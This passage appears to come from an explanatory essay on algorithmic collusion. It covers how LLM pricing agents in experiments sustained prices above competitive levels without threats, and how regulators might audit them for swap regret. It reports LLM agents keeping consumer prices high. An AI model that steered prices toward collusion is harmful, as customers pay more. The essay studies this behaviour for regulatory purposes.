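An LLM pricing agent isn't guaranteed to have low regret, because its goal is a sentence in a prompt and nothing makes it correct its mistakes at a known rate. But the mechanism doesn't need the full guarantee. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) describes the learner as a seller that learns to respond well to at least any rival with a fixed price distribution. A model like gpt-oss-20b, which passed Tran and Yu's fixed-rival test, might therefore be able to serve as the learner, though a rival that draws prices at random would be a harder test.

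The other seller has to keep to its prices whatever the learner does. An LLM agent might do this out of habit, or because it can't see its rival, like the uninformed DeepSeek agent in Keppo and colleagues' study. That agent charged 1.60 and its rival 1.55, close to the 1.64 and 1.55 that a foresighted leader and its myopic rival would charge. Both firms earned more than the Nash profit without threatening each other.

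In the standard market, however, this mechanism is too weak to explain most of the high prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend their theorem to logit demand only when customers are sensitive enough to price differences and must buy from one of the firms. Customers in the standard market can choose not to buy, and many stay with the more expensive firm. Prices of 1.64 and 1.55 give an average price index of about 0.26, compared with 0.70 for the GPT-5.2 markets that Fish and colleagues ran. A firm could push both prices higher by committing to a price above 1.64, but it would earn less.

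Most LLM agents also see and respond to their rival's prices. GPT-5.2 matched price cuts in full, so it doesn't resemble a seller that never reacts. The long-run guarantees don't fit these experiments well either, because most runs with LLMs last 300 periods or fewer. In the winner-takes-all markets that Bichler and colleagues simulated, pairs of conventional algorithms that learned only from their own profits needed a median of about 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices.

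The idea fits better where two agents play different roles. In Bichler and colleagues' markets with mixed interfaces, for example, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other undercut it.

### What a regulator could prohibit

Under current US law, firms are liable for price-fixing only if they have an express agreement, so they aren't liable when their algorithms arrive at high prices independently. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that extending the law to ban algorithms that punish price cuts wouldn't be enough, because prices can stay high without any punishment when one seller uses a learning algorithm and the other draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution.

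Hartline would instead allow only algorithms with no swap regret, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. He doesn't regard the fixed-lottery case as collusion, which he calls "a two-way thing". A single seller should be able to avoid colluding whatever its rivals do, and it can prove that it has done so by showing low swap regret. The *Clarification* likewise treats the learner as competitive and the other seller as non-competitive. An audit of both sellers would catch the one using the lottery, because its regret is high.

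Aaron Roth, who co-wrote *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, doubts that high regret is a good reason to prohibit an algorithm. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," he told Quanta, adding that this has not historically been illegal. A seller that uses the same simple pricing rule every day may not know that it is keeping its rival's price high. Roth says the lesson of the work is that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out", and he doesn't offer another basis for prohibiting algorithms.

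Hartline's rule would work only if nearly everyone had to follow it. If one firm adopts a compliant algorithm and its rival is exempt, the rival can profit by committing to high prices, and the compliant firm will raise its prices too. Hartline accepts that his rule wouldn't prevent every bad outcome when compliant algorithms compete with people. The rule would also prohibit some fairly mild behaviour. A firm that steadily charged 1.64 in the standard market would have a regret of about 1.7 per period, even though it neither threatened its rival nor failed to maximise its own profit.

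For LLM agents, the audit's main attraction is that a regulator wouldn't need to decide whether a high price came from error or strategy. Two agents that always charged 1.925 would fail either way if the regulator knew their costs. Hartline and colleagues present the audit as a per se rule, which prohibits a practice without examining its effects in each case. Where costs are uncertain, they would add a case-by-case investigation of which costs are reasonable.

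Firms would find it hard to comply, because most LLM agents output a single price and don't record the probabilities of the others. A firm could estimate those probabilities by sending the same prompt many times. Luo and colleagues sent it 16 times for each pair of past prices. But if the agent never chose a low price, the refined audit would make the worst-case assumption about what that price might have earned. To pass, the firm might have to make its agent try the price cuts it had been avoiding.
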